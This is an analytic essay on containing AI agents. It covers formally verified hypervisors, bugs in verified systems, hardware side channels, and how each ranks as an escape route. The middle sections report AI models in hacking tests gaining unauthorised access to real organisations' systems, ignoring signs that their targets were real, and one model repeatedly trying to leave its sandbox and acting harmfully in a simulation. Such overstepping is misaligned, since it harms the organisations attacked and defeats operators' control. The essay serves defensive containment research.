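As far as is publicly known, Amazon has gone further than any other large cloud company in proving that its virtual machines are isolated. Its hypervisor, Nitro, is hard to verify because it also handles scheduling, device drivers and other tasks. Amazon therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor can no longer access a customer's memory or registers directly and has to go through the engine, which checks every request.

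*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the proofs in December 2025, when they were about 260,000 lines long. They have since grown to about 330,000 lines, a scale that Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* compares to that of the seL4 project. The engine is always on in virtual machines that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

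The theorems establish that the verified operations do what their specification requires, always finish, and never read or write outside their own memory. They also establish integrity and confidentiality. For confidentiality, write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. The proof shows, roughly, that

s ~ t ⇒ step(s) ~ step(t)

so two states that look the same to the observer still look the same after the system takes a step. This is noninterference applied one step at a time, with an exception for information that the specification allows a virtual machine to release.

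Amazon acknowledges gaps in the proofs. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi says they assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, say it does not yet cover managing devices attached through PCI or passing interrupts to virtual machines. The device gap matters for AI because servers usually connect graphics processors through PCI.

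NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL* adds that the proofs rest on a specification of the Graviton5's architecture. Spectre showed that a processor can meet such a specification and still leak information. Neither Amazon Science's explanation nor the summary by Chong and colleagues mentions timing. If the theorem's states do not include timing, s ~ t does not cover an observer who can measure it, and customers depend on AWS's rules about sharing cores for protection against timing attacks.

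Nitro therefore combines a proof about software with engineering rules about hardware. If the hardware assumption failed, the isolation could break without contradicting any theorem, as with seL4. Amazon plans to let outside reviewers inspect the code and the proofs, which would let them check exactly what the model leaves out.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

A sandbox may fail in software that its proof doesn't cover before it fails at the level of the chip. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research systems that each keep copies of data on several computers. They read the code, fed the programs damaged or unexpected input, and found 16 bugs.

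| System | Code that connects to the network and disk | Verification tools | Specifications | Proved protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. The bugs they did find were where the proved code met everything else, usually in a few hundred lines that made a wrong assumption. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that one read from the network would always return a client's whole request, and could crash when it returned only part. Chapar assumed that the network never lost or repeated a message. Two bugs in IronFleet's tools could make them approve an incorrect program.

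The study excluded hardware faults, so it cannot show whether they are rarer than software faults. It also covered only three prototypes. But the faults in seL4, a mature system in commercial use, were also in operations that the proofs assumed to be correct.

*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found non-trivial bugs in the specifications of software that others had already verified. To save effort, verifiers often replace a function with a simplified stand-in when they check the code that calls it, and one incorrect stand-in hid an error. Some bugs had survived for years even though routine checks had shown that parts of a specification never ran.

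Faults of this kind are fairly easy to find once someone tests the unproved parts of a system. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests only those parts, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. Testing a processor for unknown leaks is much harder, particularly when the manufacturer keeps the design secret.

### The incidents of 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in all four cases. The same outside company had built all the test environments.

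The models reached the internet without having to defeat a kernel, a hypervisor or a chip. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the sandbox had not failed in this case either.

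An OpenAI test agent broke out of a sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, calls this more a story about containment than about an attacker. McKerchar thinks long-established cybersecurity basics still decide how such cases turn out.

None of the causes given in these accounts is a hardware leak like Spectre or Rowhammer, but Anthropic's search might have missed one. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An agent that read another program's secrets through a cache, inside a sandbox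 with no internet connection, might have left none of the signs that the first stage looked for.

The incidents also show that a proof has to cover the right layer. The Nitro Isolation Engine enforces the separation between virtual machines, but other software determines what to separate and what to connect. All the engine's theorems could hold for a virtual machine with an open internet connection. Similarly, ARIA's proposed proof that an agent can use only the connections it has permission for could still hold if someone granted the wrong permission by mistake.

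Checking the configuration would have been more useful. The check would have had to confirm that no path led from the test machine to the internet, which can be done without modeling the processor. In these tests, the model's instructions included that rule, but the network allowed a connection.

### Why the record may understate the risk

Sceptics can accept this record and still worry most about chips. An attacker usually takes the easiest way in, so a list of past incidents shows which way was easiest and little about how hard the others were. Let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be what it would cost an attacker to get through by each of n routes. The protection that the whole system offers is

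min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose a misconfiguration takes an hour to exploit, a software bug 100 hours and a chip-level leak 1,000 hours. Every attacker who knows all three routes uses the misconfiguration, and the record of attacks contains none at the chip level. The record would look the same if the leak took a million hours to exploit. If the operator corrects the configuration, the quickest attack takes 100 hours. If proofs then remove the software bug, the quickest attack takes 1,000 hours, and the chip becomes the system's weakest point even though it hasn't changed.

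Better proofs could therefore make escapes rarer overall, with hardware leaks causing a larger share of those that remain. This is the argument made by some supporters of formal methods, who expect a sufficiently capable AI to get out of a verified sandbox through side channels.

Some of the behaviour in Anthropic's report supports it. Individual runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and when one approach failed, Claude Mythos 5 tried others. Anthropic later gave its models tasks that required probing or breaking a sandbox's boundary, and Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave the sandbox. In a simulation based on one incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. These figures measure willingness more than skill, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them to real settings because the newer models acted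 only after stating that the environment was simulated.

The argument is weaker where a leak would give an agent nothing it could use. Spectre reveals data but does not open a network connection, so an agent would need to find something like a password or a key. If an operator gives the agent its own server and keeps valuable secrets off it, there is much less to steal. A separate server also protects other customers from Rowhammer, but the agent might still be able to corrupt the data of the hypervisor on its own machine. Rowhammer therefore seems a more serious problem for containment than Spectre.

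### How AI changes the costs

AI is reducing the work needed to prove software correct. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years. In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to help verify a somewhat smaller operating system in 102 days. The comparison is rough because the systems and the properties differ, but a proof about a sandbox's kernel no longer takes a decade of work.

AI is also finding faults in existing software. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to write formal specifications of a system's code, then checks every state the specification allows, up to the limits of the search. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and 207 of the bugs were new. The researchers had reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The tool found about a fifth of the bugs while reading and modelling the code, before any checking began.

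More than 99 per cent of the rules *Specula* generated were safety properties, which forbid something bad from happening in a single run. Secrecy is not a safety property, so a tool that writes only such rules would not find a timing leak, even if it removed many other bugs.

The same abilities may help people or AI systems find flaws in chips. Automated search was already finding such flaws without language models. Revizor found unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, and Blacksmith found ways round the defences in DDR4 memory. Experts still had to build both tools and interpret the results, work that AI could take over. AI could also help manufacturers, who can run such searches on a design before they make the chip. AI-assisted proofs can expose mistakes too, such as the bug that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in the formal description of RISC-V, though an error in a description is much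 easier to correct than one in silicon.

Software is easier to repair than hardware. Operators can install a corrected program within days, but many faulty chips will stay in use for years. Manufacturers can reduce some leaks with updates, which usually slow the chip, but they cannot redesign a memory cell that is already in a server. If AI makes flaws easier to find, chips could therefore move towards the top of the list of risks, even if AI is no better at finding hardware flaws than software flaws.

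### What would change the ranking

Judging by these incidents, an operator who wants to contain an AI agent should worry first about configuration and permissions, then about bugs in the unproved software around the sandbox, and then about the chip. The chip already ranks higher for an operator who has proved the kernel correct and checked the network settings automatically, but still lets agents share processors with programs that hold valuable keys.

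The most direct evidence against the ranking would be a confirmed incident in which an agent obtained a secret through a side channel or changed data by flipping bits. Investigators would have to look for such an incident. Reports from error-correcting memory might reveal some bit flips, but network traffic logs would miss a leak entirely inside one machine.

Operators could test the boundary between virtual machines before an incident occurs. On their own isolated test hardware, they could put an agent in a correctly configured sandbox, place a worthless secret in a neighbouring virtual machine, and measure whether successive models can obtain it and how much computing time they need. If no model succeeded even with a lot of computing time, the chip's low ranking would be justified for now. If the time needed fell from one model to the next, operators would have reason to move agents to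 separate hardware before the first real incident. Testers would also need to include models without the usual safeguards, as Anthropic did in its hacking tests, because a model that refuses to try does not test the boundary.

Other evidence could lower the estimated risk from chips. A manufacturer might publish a contract for a fast commercial processor and prove that the design meets it, or a memory standard with activation counting might withstand several years of attacks by well-equipped researchers. Progress on software, by contrast, would increase the share of escapes that chips account for, because fewer would happen through open connections and ordinary bugs.
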